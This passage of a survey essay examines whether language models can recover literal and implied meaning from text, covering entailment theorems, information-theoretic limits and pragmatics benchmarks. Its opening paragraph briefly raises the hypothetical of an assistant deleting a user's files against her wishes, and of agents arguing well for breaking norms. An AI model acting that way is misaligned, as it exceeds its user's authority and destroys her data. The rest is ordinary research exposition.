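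Schlangen and Fenoglio therefore disagree about what participation is. If it consists of abilities to give reasons and respond to them, assistants may have it to some degree, and experiments can measure how much. If it is a social position, experiments on models are irrelevant. A drawback of Fenoglio's answer is that a model's lack of standing does not predict its behaviour. A user can infer from it who will be responsible for her files, but not whether the assistant will delete them. Schlangen's criterion is more informative about behaviour, but meeting it does not guarantee good conduct, since people who take part fully in a practice of giving reasons still break its norms and can sometimes argue well for doing so.

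## Whether literal meaning can be recovered from a record of use

Gubelmann argued that a model can infer the norms for a word from the patterns they leave in text. This assumes that the patterns fit only one set of norms, when several might fit. The same difficulty arises for literal meaning. A learner that has only a record of what people said must work out both what the words mean and how speakers choose among them, and different combinations of the two can produce the same record.

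### Two explanations of one record

In an invented example, a school inspector spends several years recording the exam results of thousands of classes and what each teacher said about them. When some but not all of the students passed, the teacher always said "some". When everyone passed, the teacher said "all" two thirds of the time and "some" otherwise.

One explanation is that "some" means "at least one" and that teachers try to be informative. The Rational Speech Act model gave these same frequencies earlier for such a speaker. Another explanation is that "some" means "some but not all" and that teachers are careless, using the wrong word a third of the time when everyone passes.

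| What the inspector recorded | If "some" means "at least one" | If "some" means "some but not all" |
|---|---|---|
| Not everyone passed, teacher said "some" | True | True |
| Everyone passed, teacher said "all" | True and informative | True |
| Everyone passed, teacher said "some" | True but less informative | False, a mistake |

A longer record would not help, because both explanations predict exactly the same frequencies. The inspector faces this problem despite having the results, which a model trained on text does not have. Lewis's version of the problem arose because well-informed speakers rarely say "some" when "all" is true. Here they often do, but the meaning is still uncertain because the inspector can't tell an uninformative remark from a false one.

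A more varied record could separate the explanations. Suppose teachers also say "Some, in fact all, of the students passed". The speaker is adding information if "some" means "at least one", but contradicting herself if it means "some but not all". On the second explanation, these teachers could be correcting a mistake mid-sentence, but people correct mistakes in both directions, and English speakers who use this phrase nearly always go from the weaker word to the stronger one. The circumstances could also help, since teachers should make fewer mistakes with the marks in front of them, whereas a preference for informative words should depend more on what the audience wants to know.

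All of this evidence relies on assumptions about speakers, for example, that they avoid contradicting themselves and are more accurate when they are careful. Without such assumptions, a learner could maintain that "some" means almost anything by inventing a strange enough account of how people choose their words.

### Truthful speakers

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, trace the question of what a learner can work out from examples alone back to E. Mark Gold. In 1967 he showed that a learner who receives an endless supply of grammatical sentences, but never finds out which sentences are ungrammatical, cannot in general be sure of arriving at the right grammar. Someone who learns meanings from books has a similar problem, since books do not come with a list of false sentences. A learner that knows how often people write each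 sentence has a way around this problem, because it can treat a sentence's rarity as evidence.

In 2022, William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen used this idea to study entailment. They imagined an ideal language model, whose probabilities exactly match those of the text it learned from, and asked whether one could tell from the probabilities alone which sentences entail which. The answer depends on who wrote the text. Their simplest writer is a "uniformly truthful" speaker, who knows the situation and picks at random from the sentences that are true in it, always with the option of stopping. This speaker never says anything false but doesn't try to be informative or brief.

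Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. For uniformly truthful speakers:

x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx)

A learner can test whether x entails y by checking whether people who have said x go on to say y as often as they repeat x. The Rational Speech Act example has two equally likely worlds. In the "not all" world, the speaker can say "some" or stop, each with probability 1/2. In the "all" world, she can say "some", say "all" or stop, each with probability 1/3.

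A text that begins with "all" can come only from the all-world. The probability of "all" followed by "some" is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18. The probability of "all" followed by "all" is also 1/18, so "all" entails "some".

In the other direction, "some" followed by "all" is again possible only in the all-world, with probability 1/18, or 4/72. "Some" followed by "some" can come from either world. The not-all world contributes 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 9/72 and the all-world 4/72, for a total of 13/72. Since 4/72 is less than 13/72, "some" does not entail "all".

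The test works because y is as likely as a repetition of x in every world where both are true, and impossible in any world where x is true and y is false. Any world of the second kind makes p(xy) lower than p(xx), so the two can be equal only if there are no such worlds.

This speaker follows only one of Grice's maxims, truthfulness, so a learner does not always need informative speakers to recover entailment. However, the speaker must also have no preferences among true sentences, which is a strong assumption. Suppose she thinks adding "some" after "all" is pointless and never does it. Then the probability of "all" followed by "some" is zero, and the test wrongly indicates that "all" doesn't entail "some".

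### Speakers who avoid redundancy

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore proved a second theorem for Gricean speakers. Having said x in world w, such a speaker says y with a probability in proportion to:

exp(α × [information that y adds after x, in w] − [cost of y])

As before, α is the speaker's rationality. A true sentence that tells the listener nothing new adds no information, and a false one moves the listener away from the truth. The theorem is:

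x entails y if and only if p(xy) ÷ p(x, stop) = p(yy) ÷ p(y, stop)

The left side compares saying y after x with stopping after x. If x entails y, then y adds no information after x, so only the effort of saying it makes it less likely than stopping. The right side measures this effort separately, by how often people repeat y right after saying it. The equation holds if y is as redundant after x as it is after itself.

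Suppose α is 1 and the cost of either word halves its chance compared with stopping. Once the speaker has said "all", the listener knows everything, so "some" is half as likely as stopping. The same is true after an earlier "some". The two sides match, and "all" entails "some".

To check whether "some" entails "all", we compare how likely "all" is, relative to stopping, after "some" and after "all". Suppose the speaker has said "some". In the not-all world, "all" is false, so she never adds it. In the all-world, adding "all" raises the listener's probability for the true world from 1/2 to 1. This doubles the chance that she says it and cancels the penalty for the extra word, so "all" is as likely as stopping. Across texts that begin with "some", "all" is 9/34 (about 0.26) as likely as stopping. After "all", it is half as likely as stopping. These ratios differ, so "some" doesn't entail "all".

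The researchers later published an erratum to this theorem. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* that the two sides can also match when y nearly contradicts x. In that case, y is false in most of the situations where x is true, but so informative in the few others that the effects can cancel out. A match is therefore evidence of entailment only if such pairs are rare.

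Both theorems recover literal meaning by assuming how speakers use language. The equation for uniformly truthful speakers gives wrong answers about Gricean ones, so a learner has to know which kind of speaker produced the text before choosing an equation. A more general theorem in the 2022 paper covers speakers of any kind. It shows that the probabilities of texts contain all the information about entailment, as long as any two sets of meanings that disagree about entailment would give at least one text a different probability. But this theorem still holds the kind of speaker fixed. The two explanations of the inspector's record differ about the speakers as well as the word, so the theorem cannot be used to decide between them. It also does not provide a method for finding the entailments, and there may be no method that a computer could carry out.

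These results fit the view that literal meaning is distinct from conversational norms, since the proofs describe the truth conditions and the speaker separately. They also support the weaker claim about evidence that remains from the use theory, which is that working out what sentences mean from text requires knowing something about how people choose what to write.

### How much text the method needs

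An ideal language model has exact probabilities, but a real learner must estimate them. The simplest way is to count how often each pair of sentences occurs. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen calculated how many sentences this would take for Gricean text:

number of sentences ≈ 128 × 21^(k + 1) ÷ (δ × ε²)

Here k is the length of the sentences in words, δ allows for the risk that the estimate fails, and ε is the largest acceptable error in the score. The researchers set δ to 0.1 and ε to 1. The number 21 comes from an estimate that English is about as unpredictable as if a writer chose each word from 20 equally likely options.

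The formula gives about 10^10 training sentences for four-word sentences, a figure the researchers compare with the amount of text used for GPT-3. For ten-word sentences, it gives about 10^17, ten million times as many. "Some of the students who own tortoises failed the harbour pilots' exam" has twelve words and would need about 2 × 10^20. The figures are rough, but each extra word multiplies the requirement by 21, so slightly different assumptions would not make counting practical.

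A language model can do better than counting because it generalises from sentences it has seen to sentences it hasn't. To test this, researchers used an artificial language with seven utterances and three possible worlds. A simulated Gricean speaker wrote up to 10 million texts in it. The researchers compared simple counting with a trigram model, which predicts each utterance from the two before it, on about 1.1 million pairs of texts. Both methods separated entailed pairs from the others better than chance, and the trigram model needed less data.

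Still, the researchers doubted that the method would work on ordinary language models. It depends on the probability of y followed by y, and people almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. A model can predict text very well and still be badly wrong about such repetitions, because they barely affect its average error. The learner could do without the repetitions if it knew the cost of each sentence from another source, but text doesn't state those costs.

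### The test on real language models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues applied the Gricean test to real models. They turned the equation into a score by taking logarithms and subtracting one side from the other:

score = log p(xy) − log p(x, stop) − log p(yy) + log p(y, stop)

According to the theorem, the score is zero if x entails y. The researchers expected most other pairs to score higher, because a speaker has more reason to say something new than something redundant. For example, after "I have two cats", a speaker might naturally add "One is orange", but "I have a cat" would be odd.

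They used the smallest and largest public versions of six model families, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. Some were base models and others had gone through post-training. Four collections of sentence pairs covered a broad range of topics: RTE (2,490 pairs), MNLI (392,702), WaNLI (102,885) and ANLI (100,459). The researchers also wrote five smaller sets, each for a particular kind of entailment.

The scores distinguished entailed pairs from the rest better than chance on all four broad collections, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. Entailed pairs scored higher, meaning the models assigned a higher probability to a continuation that was entailed than to one that was not. With the direction reversed, the test also did better than a comparison based only on sentence length. Models that predicted text more accurately generally did better on the reversed test, and one model,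 Pythia-12b, improved on it during training.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict entailment from the four probabilities. Its weights broadly resembled the reversed test, but it relied less on the probabilities for repeating y. Language models tend to copy text that has just appeared, so they may overestimate how often people repeat a sentence.

The smaller sets gave mixed results:

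| Kind of entailment | First sentence | Entailed | Not entailed | Direction that worked better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" and "or" | I saw James. | I saw James or Olivia. | I saw James and Olivia. | Original |
| Numbers | At least two of the crops failed. | At least one of the crops failed. | At least three of the crops failed. | Mostly original |
| "All" and "some" | All of the crops failed. | Some of the crops failed. | None of the crops failed. | Reversed |
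| Passives | Olivia saw Mia. | Mia was seen. | Olivia was seen. | Reversed |
| Indirect objects | Liam baked Noah a cake. | Liam baked a cake. | Liam baked Noah. | Reversed |

Grice would lead us to expect the first two rows, since someone who has just written "I saw James" has little reason to add "I saw James or Olivia".

The original theory also predicts the result in the row for "all" and "some", because the sentence with "none" contradicts the first sentence, and contradictions should score lower than entailments. The result is mild evidence that the models had learned the weaker meaning of "some". If "some" meant "some but not all", both continuations would contradict "All of the crops failed", and there would be less reason for either to score higher. But the result doesn't show that a model would judge "some" to be true when every crop failed. When the researchers removed contradictions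 and repeated all their analyses, the overall pattern was similar, although some correlations with model quality became weaker.

The passive sentences are more informative about whether the models track meaning. In the broad collections, an entailed sentence may share more words with the first sentence, and that overlap alone could make it more likely. Overlap can't explain the difference between "Mia was seen" and "Olivia was seen", because each repeats one name from the first sentence. To prefer the right one, a model needs some information about who saw whom.

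### Why people repeat themselves

If people avoided redundancy as strictly as Gricean speakers, they would hardly ever write a sentence that followed from the text before it. To find out how often people do, Merrill, Wu and colleagues took runs of six sentences from several sources and looked for runs in which the first five sentences entailed the sixth. They kept only those that two automatic classifiers both labeled as entailments, then removed the wrong ones by hand.

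| Source of text | Sentences entailed by the five before them |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.24% |
| Books | 0.27% |
| Reuters news | 0.38% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.50% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 0.82% |
| Multi-News, a collection of news texts | 1.88% |

These percentages are small but far higher than the model of a Gricean speaker allows. Suppose every redundant sentence had one alternative of the same length that would have given the reader about 14 bits of new information, which the researchers consider a cautious assumption. A Gricean speaker would then choose the redundant sentence at most about once in 22,000 times. Even the Wikipedia figure is about 50 times as high.

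About 44 per cent of the redundant sentences repeated an earlier statement. One Yelp reviewer complained about a lemon in his beer and then added that it was a lemon and not an orange. About 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions, as when another reviewer listed everything wrong with some oysters and then called them disappointing.

Repetition makes sense if a writer worries that readers will miss something. To account for this, the researchers derived a new version of the test that repeats the first sentence several times before adding the second. If worry about inattentive readers had caused the reversal, the new test should have worked in the original direction, but it still worked better in reverse. It was more accurate overall, but replacing the repeated sentences with blank spaces produced much of the same gain, so the models were probably benefiting from extra steps of computation.

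Conclusions are a more promising explanation. The details about the oysters make the final verdict easier to take in, so how hard a sentence is to process may depend on what came before it. If the first sentence makes an entailed one much easier to process, the entailed sentence can become more likely than an unrelated one. The researchers predicted that irrelevant material would weaken this effect. They added remarks such as "James lives in Tokyo" between "Olivia lives in Paris" and "Olivia lives in France", and the scores fell for all the models with around 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The results for smaller models were inconsistent. This account could also explain why "or" behaves differently, since "I saw James" does not prepare the reader for Olivia. But the researchers devised it after seeing the results, and it does not yet predict which kinds of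 sentence will reverse the test. They also acknowledge that the reversal might come from errors in the models' probabilities rather than from how people write.

The reversal shows how much the assumptions about speakers matter. Researchers who had only the text and the original theory would have misclassified most of the broad collections, because they would have assumed that redundancy makes a sentence unlikely. Comparing the scores with pairs that people had already labelled revealed the right direction. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about entailment, but reading it correctly required either a better theory of speakers or independent knowledge of what the sentences meant.

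A language model might represent entailment in some way other than the researchers' equation and use it whenever that helps with prediction. The probabilities of sentence pairs are also only one kind of evidence about what a model has learned. Another is its answers to direct questions, which can change with the conditions. For example, *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that most of the models tested read "some", "or" or both more literally when they reasoned before answering.

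### What an utterance leaves out

Merrill and his co-authors asked whether text contains enough information about the relations between sentences. Cheng and Cotterell asked how much a single utterance reveals about what the speaker intended. They describe communication in terms of the intended meaning M, the utterance U and the context C. The context includes everything else the speaker and listener share, from the room they are in to their earlier conversation.

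They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. Choosing between two equally likely possibilities involves one bit of uncertainty, and choosing among four involves two. H(M | U) is the average uncertainty about the intended meaning that remains once the listener has the utterance. It has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part, H(M | U, C), is the uncertainty that remains when the listener also knows the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume that it is usually small, because people mostly understand one another. The second part, I(M; C | U), is the information the context adds to the utterance.

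A user who says "delete the old files" might mean the files from before January, the duplicates, the files for finished projects or everything in a folder called "old". If these four meanings are equally likely given the words alone, the words leave two bits of uncertainty. If the context would settle which one the user means, it would remove both bits and leave no uncertainty.

Any representation that a model computes from the words alone contains no more information about the intended meaning than the words do. Cheng and Cotterell combine this fact with a standard result called Fano's inequality, which converts uncertainty into a limit on how often a guess can be right:

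success ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − h(success)] ÷ log(number of meanings − 1)

Here, h(success) is the uncertainty about whether a guess will be right, given the success rate. The success rate appears on both sides, so a computer has to solve for it. In the files example, the limit is 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among four equally likely meanings. More training data would not raise this limit, because the missing information is not in the words.

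Cheng and Cotterell first checked the limit on small artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen utterances. Ten of the utterances each had a fixed meaning, while the meaning of the other five changed with the context, much as "tomorrow" refers to a different date each day. The researchers varied how often speakers used each kind. A small neural network that received only the utterances did better when speakers relied less on context, and it never exceeded the limit.

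### Missing pronouns and colours

Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun that the listener can supply. After dinner with a friend, someone can ask the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?" and the friend will understand that the question is about her. Cheng and Cotterell used 904,996 lines from Chinese television subtitles, each with exactly one pronoun, either spoken or omitted. The speakers omitted it in 20.3 per cent of the lines.

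The researchers gave individual lines to six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, three trained on text alone and three that could also process images. They then trained a small network to identify the pronoun from each model's internal activity. They calculated that the highest possible accuracy was about 94 per cent. A simple program that copied the pronoun if there was one, and otherwise guessed "I", was right about 85 per cent of the time, and none of the models did much better.

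Most of that 85 per cent comes from the lines with a spoken pronoun. If the simple program got all of those right, it was correct on only about a quarter of the lines without one. By the same arithmetic, the ceiling on those lines would be about 70 per cent, so the models fell well short of it. The ceiling also appears to leave out useful evidence. Cheng and Cotterell classify the utterances into 13 forms, one for each of 12 pronouns and one for a missing pronoun. But the other words in a line can also help, since a question about chewing gum is more likely to be about "you" than "I".

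The second experiment used records of a speaker describing one of three colour chips so that a listener, who saw the same chips, could pick it out. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. They gave the models only the description, such as "Darkish red", and trained a network to estimate the colour. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.2 of the real colour, with each of the three colour dimensions scaled from 0 to 1. All the models scored below the calculated ceiling of 70 per cent.

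The colour ceiling is less secure than the general argument. To apply Fano's inequality to a continuous range of colours, Cheng and Cotterell divide it into regions and claim that any estimate within the tolerance falls in the correct region, but two similar shades can lie on opposite sides of a boundary. They also estimate the remaining uncertainty from the performance of a classifier built on a language model. If a better classifier could extract more information from the descriptions, the true ceiling would be higher. The experiment shows that descriptions often leave the exact shade open, but 70 per cent is not a proven limit for every system.

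### Literal meaning and longer texts

Cheng and Cotterell chose to study intended meaning, and their result does not set the same limit on literal meaning. Someone who finds an unsigned, undated note that says "I'll be back tomorrow" doesn't know who will return or when. More experience with English would not help, but the reader still understands the note, because they know that "I" refers to whoever wrote it and "tomorrow" to the day after it was written. Similarly, a model that cannot tell which files a user wants to delete may still know what "old" and "file" mean. People also face the limit on what an utterance reveals. A Mandarin speaker who read one subtitle without seeing the programme would have to guess at the missing pronoun.

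Cheng and Cotterell compare their work with an earlier result that does concern literal meaning. In 2021, Merrill and other colleagues proved that there are languages, in a class where meaning depends on context, for which a learner cannot work out from text whether two expressions have the same denotation (roughly, what they stand for), even with unlimited data and access to a source of information about meaning. The proof shows that no method works for every possible language, but not that learning fails for English. The 2022 theorems are more optimistic because they rest on more assumptions about the speakers.

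The title of Cheng and Cotterell's paper refers to learning from textual corpora, but their experiments used isolated utterances. The models had less information than Bender and Koller's octopus, which could overhear whole conversations. A novel, by contrast, may describe the dinner, name the people at the table and report the answer to the question about chewing gum. From many such passages, a model could learn how context determines a missing pronoun, even if it could not identify the pronoun in an isolated line. In Cheng and Cotterell's terms, earlier text is part of the context C, so a model that reads a long passage has the utterance and part of C.

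An assistant told to "delete the old files" may also have the user's previous messages and a list of files with their dates. These can reduce its uncertainty, but they may not show that a photograph is the only copy. Cheng and Cotterell consider only a single message from a speaker to a listener, not conversations in which the listener can ask what the speaker means.

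## When trained models learn literal and implied meaning

A language model could learn literal meaning first and then the norms of conversation, or it could learn a mixture and separate the two later, if at all. These routes should lead to different mistakes. A model that learns literal meaning first should default to the literal reading when uncertain, and treat "Can you pass the salt?" as a question about ability. A model that learns a mixture should sometimes draw an implicature where it doesn't belong, and classify "Some of the students passed" as false when everyone passed. A model that has learned neither kind of meaning should answer roughly at random.

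Most of the evidence comes from comparing fully trained models of different sizes, or one model before and after post-training. The weaker model is a convenient but imperfect substitute for an earlier stage of learning.

### Errors on multiple-choice questions

The best-known evidence for the first route is an experiment that Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) describe in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*. They tested seven phenomena: white lies, indirect requests, irony, flouted maxims, metaphor, jokes, and whether two sentences form a coherent story. In one question, Nate is about to leave the house when his wife points at a full bag of rubbish and asks "Are you going out?" The model has to choose what she is trying to convey:

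- She wants Nate to take the rubbish out (the intended meaning).
- She wants to know his plans (the literal reading).
- She wants him to bring his friends over, or to spend more time with the family (two distractors).

The distractors let the researchers tell literal errors from random ones. The researchers compared only the probabilities that the models assigned to the answer numbers, so the models did not have to write anything. They tested seven models, from GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to text-davinci-002, a much larger OpenAI model, and compared them with 374 people.

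GPT-2 and the smallest OpenAI model performed at about chance. Two models of intermediate ability preferred the literal answer. The largest models mostly chose the intended meaning, and when they were wrong, they usually chose the literal one. People made the same kind of mistake, though less often than text-davinci-002. The first route predicts this progression from chance to literal to intended meaning, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the larger models' failures probably don't come from ignorance of basic meaning.

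However, the progression may not show how models learn, because GPT-2 was the only base model and the others had been through various kinds of further training. GPT-2 may have scored at chance because it could not handle a numbered question, whatever it knew about language. Choosing the literal answer also does not require much knowledge of truth conditions. A model could choose "She wants to know Nate's plans" because it is the closest paraphrase of "Are you going out?" When the researchers shuffled the words of the stories, the best models still did reasonably well on every task except metaphor, so they must have relied partly on which words were present.

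Some errors were figurative. In the metaphor questions, two of the largest models preferred an incorrect figurative answer to the completely literal one.

Indirect requests raise a more basic problem for the first route. Hu and colleagues point out that writers rarely explain such a request but may report what happened next, such as someone closing the window after hearing "It's cold in here". A model could learn from such passages that the remark leads to a closed window without first working out what the remark literally means. Removing the story from the questions lowered performance less on indirect requests than on irony, for both people and models, which suggests that the wording of many requests is enough to show what the speaker wants.

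### Small models and the word "some"

For "some", there is evidence that small models instead favour the implied meaning, "not all". In *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, Cho and Kim (2024) studied GPT-2 and BERT, an early model that learned by filling in missing words. They measured whether a model's representation of a sentence with "some" was closer to the literal reading or to "not all". Even without context, the models favoured "not all". Cho and Kim suggest that the models had absorbed the implicature from how people use the word in their training text.

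This looks like the blend that the second route predicts. The measure is imprecise, though, because "some" and "not all" could have similar representations just because they occur in similar passages. It also doesn't show whether the models would have judged "some students passed" false of a class in which everyone passed.

The two studies suggest that a weak model tends towards whichever reading is easier to find in text. Writers mostly use "some" where "all" is false or unknown, so the implied reading is more common. They seldom explain what an ironic remark means, so its literal reading is easier to find. If so, whether models learn the literal or the implied meaning first depends on the kind of implied meaning.

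### Yes-or-no implicatures

Another early result suggested that pragmatic ability came mainly from post-training rather than prediction. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested models on exchanges in which an indirect answer implies "yes" or "no". For example, someone who is asked "Did you leave fingerprints?" replies "I wore gloves". The model passes if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", so guessing would be right about half the time.

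The researchers compared four groups of models: base models, models trained further on conversations, models trained to follow instructions using one instruction for each collection of questions, and models trained using a separate instruction for each example. Only the last group came reasonably close to human accuracy, and its accuracy also rose most consistently with size. The best base model would have needed at least five times as many parameters to match that group. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, wrote fluent English but scored 57.7 per cent.

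This is roughly the score we would expect if prediction had taught GPT-3 what sentences mean but not what people convey by them. But the test can't confirm that GPT-3 learned what sentences mean. "I wore gloves" is literally neither a yes nor a no, so a wrong answer cannot count as a literal reading.

### Following models through three stages of training

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, returned to the question with models whose training stages are public. For six models from the OLMo-2, OLMoE and Llama 3.1 families, they tested three versions:

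- the base model;
- the model after supervised fine-tuning, which continues the prediction training on example answers;
- the model after direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other.

They added four base models from the Qwen-3 family, which made 22 models in all.

In a typical item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks "Are you going to the gym?" The other could reply that they have been slacking off and need to catch up, or could say "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both replies imply yes, but the second is a joke that suggests the colleagues know each other well. The model must explain the intention behind one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other.

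GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote 1,298 such items with reference explanations. Three of the researchers checked them and kept the 650 that all three approved. They then swapped the two replies in each item to get 1,300 test questions, so the test has only 650 independent items. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, compared each explanation with the reference and marked it out of 10.

Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored about 6, and the preference-trained versions generally scored 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also compared pairs of explanations, and the table gives the share in which it preferred the one from the later training stage.

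| Model | Fine-tuned against base | Preference-trained against fine-tuned | Preference-trained against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 73.1% | 80.2% | 89.2% |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion | 72.4% | 76.9% | about 90% |
| OLMo-2, 32 billion | 43.2% | 92.3% | 85.8% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion | 67.6% | 55.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 73.7% | 68.0% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 61.3% | 90.4% | 89.0% |

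The largest OLMo-2 is the exception. Its base version beat the fine-tuned version in 56.7 per cent of comparisons, though it lost heavily to the preference-trained one. In the Llama family, too, fine-tuning helped the larger model less. A plausible explanation is that a large base model has already learned much of what people convey from prediction, so it has less to gain from example answers. The results would be harder to explain if models first learned this from the examples.

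The amount of training text seems to matter as well as model size. The Qwen-3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 6.48. This was slightly above the 6.13 of an OLMo-2 base model four times as large but trained on 4 trillion tokens. The training texts also differed in content, so quantity may not fully explain the gap.

GPT-4.1 also classified what made each winning explanation better. The most common reason was that it identified the speaker's goal, which accounted for two thirds of the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model's wins. After preference training, a larger share of wins came from remarks about social roles and politeness. Human preferences may therefore convey some aspects of social norms better than example answers do, although this rests on the labels of a single automatic judge.

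### Why the two results disagree

Yu and colleagues conclude that base models already have considerable pragmatic ability, while Ruis and colleagues had found base models far behind people. Much of the disagreement disappears when newer models take the older test:

| Base model | Correct yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 51.3% |
| OPT, 13 billion | 61.0% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 57.7% |
| Qwen-3, 0.6 billion | 63.8% |
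| Qwen-3, 1.7 billion | 67.3% |
| Qwen-3, 4 billion | 69.5% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 71.7% |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion | 70.5% |
| OLMo-2, 32 billion | 75.5% |

The smallest Qwen-3 model outscored GPT-3, which has almost 300 times as many parameters. The estimate that a base model would need to be five times larger was therefore an extrapolation from the training methods of its time. The earlier researchers were right that the base models of 2022 scored barely above chance, but that result did not show a limit on what models can learn from prediction.

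The newer scores are also ambiguous. The questions come from a collection published in 2020, so a recent training corpus might include them. Recent web text may also contain answers written by AI assistants. A model trained on enough of that text would have learned partly from the results of other models' post-training, even though its own developers trained it only to predict text.

The marks out of 10 are harder to interpret, because they depend on how clearly a model explains its answer as well as on how well it understands the speaker. A base model has not learned to answer questions, and its text may drift off topic after a good first sentence. Post-training teaches a model to write the kind of orderly paragraph needed for the test. Yu and colleagues reduced this problem by showing every model the same examples of helpful answers on other subjects, but they probably did not remove it.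 Some of the rise from 6 to 8 could come from better writing.

GPT-4o wrote the references and GPT-4.1 did the marking, which adds to the doubt because explanations in the style of OpenAI's assistants may have had an advantage. In a check of 150 explanations, the judge's marks correlated with human ratings at about 0.85 for base and fine-tuned models but 0.65 for preference-trained ones. Even strong agreement would not remove the doubt, since fluent writing may also impress people.

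The test's main limitation as evidence about the order of learning is that it does not measure literal meaning. Both replies about the gym convey the same answer, and the model only has to explain the difference in manner. A model could get full marks and still treat "some" as incompatible with "all".

### Exaggerated prices and round numbers

Strong models also take words too literally, sometimes even when they have everything they need to avoid the mistake. Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, asked three assistants about the prices of kettles, watches and laptops. Someone who says a kettle cost $10,000 is almost certainly exaggerating. People also tend to hear "$50" as "about $50" and "$48" as exact.

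GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro generally interpreted the speaker too literally. Their estimates of the real price correlated with people's at only 0.37 to 0.53. But their information about typical prices was good, since their answers correlated with people's at around 0.9 when the researchers asked directly how likely each price was. They were also good at judging which prices a buyer would find expensive.

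The researchers then fed each language model's own estimates of prices and reactions into a version of the Rational Speech Act model, whose predictions correlated with human interpretations at above 0.9. The language models had produced the estimates needed to interpret the remark correctly but had not combined them when asked about the remark itself.

Adding a worked example of the reasoning to the prompt raised the correlations to between 0.56 and 0.60. A shorter example, which considered only what a toaster normally costs, raised them to between 0.60 and 0.77. An example about ordinary prices was therefore enough to improve the correlations, without a full theory of what speakers want.

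If an assistant can answer literally despite having the relevant knowledge, a smaller model's literal errors may also come from failing to apply what it has learned. Its literal answers are therefore weak evidence of the order in which it learned literal and implied meaning. Similarly, most models in a 2024 study of Chinese dialogues could pick the right interpretation of an implicature from a list but could not produce it themselves, as Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues (2025) note in *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?*.

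The assistants made a different kind of error with round numbers. They took round prices such as "$50" as exact more often than prices such as "$51", the opposite of what people do. A purely literal listener would take both as equally exact, so the assistants were not simply falling back on literal meaning. They may have given round prices a higher probability because such prices are common, whatever the speaker had said.

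### Guessing games and alternatives

*On the Same Wavelength?* tested language models on a guessing game with clues such as "early winter". Within each model family, larger models guessed more accurately, but even the largest models' guesses covered a narrower range than people's. People disagree about how cold early winter is, and a model that always gives the average answer does not reproduce this disagreement.

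Lombardi and Lenci, in *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, object to research that assumes one correct interpretation when people's interpretations vary so much. They think some answers marked wrong in multiple-choice tests may be readings that many people share. The objection is weak for the rubbish bag example, but it matters for irony and remarks between strangers.

The work on flexible alternatives by Tsvilodub and colleagues also covered roundabout wording, which usually suggests that something unusual happened. "She caused the car to stop", for example, suggests that she did not just press the brake. A listener can work this out by comparing the sentence with a plainer one, such as "She stopped the car". Language models were good at supplying these plainer alternatives.

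In *PragReST* (June 2026), a model writes its own practice problems about implied meaning, discards the poor ones, and trains on reasoning about what the speaker could have said instead. The training method uses no human labels and no stronger model as a teacher, so any improvement would have to come from reorganising or applying knowledge the model already had.

The newest models in these comparisons, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3, date from the first half of 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the mistakes described here are poor evidence about what the best assistants of late 2026 can do. The mistakes are still useful evidence about the order in which weaker models learn literal and implied meaning.

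### Models trained on child-sized collections of text

Training models on small amounts of text makes it easier to see what they can learn from limited data. The BabyLM Challenge invites researchers to train models on fewer than 10 million or 100 million words, with much of the text resembling what children hear. Askari and colleagues tested four types of model trained at each of these data sizes, along with OLMo-1B, a base model trained on 3 trillion tokens.

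They adapted a test in which children hear two answers to a question and point out the silly one. For example, one puppet answers "How do you prefer your tea?" with "With milk" and the other with "In a cup". The researchers expanded the original 25 items to 2,250 with the help of GPT-4 and checked the results by hand. A model was correct if it gave the better answer the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. With two answers to choose from, guessing would score 50 per cent. The last column gives the original scores of eight children aged six to seven.

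| Norm | Under 10 million words | Under 100 million words | OLMo-1B | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give enough information | 48% | 58% | 76% | 58% |
| Avoid redundant information | 47% | 59% | 83% | 78% |
| Be truthful | 69% | 74% | 83% | 100% |
| Be relevant | 61% | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| Be polite | 63% | 64% | 67% | 93% |

The models trained on the least text scored at chance on how much to say but well above chance on truthfulness. This fits the first route, because a model can pass the truthfulness items without any knowledge of honesty. For example, someone who is asked where he lives answers either "in London" or "on the moon", and to choose London a model only needs to have learned that people live in cities. In the items on how much to say, whether an answer like "In a cup" is useful depends on what the questioner wanted to know.

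Word frequency could produce the same pattern. Askari and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "in a cup" may get a high probability simply because it is common. They also report that scores on the two norms about the amount of information rose and fell together across the smallest models, but four models are too few to tell whether the norms have a common source.

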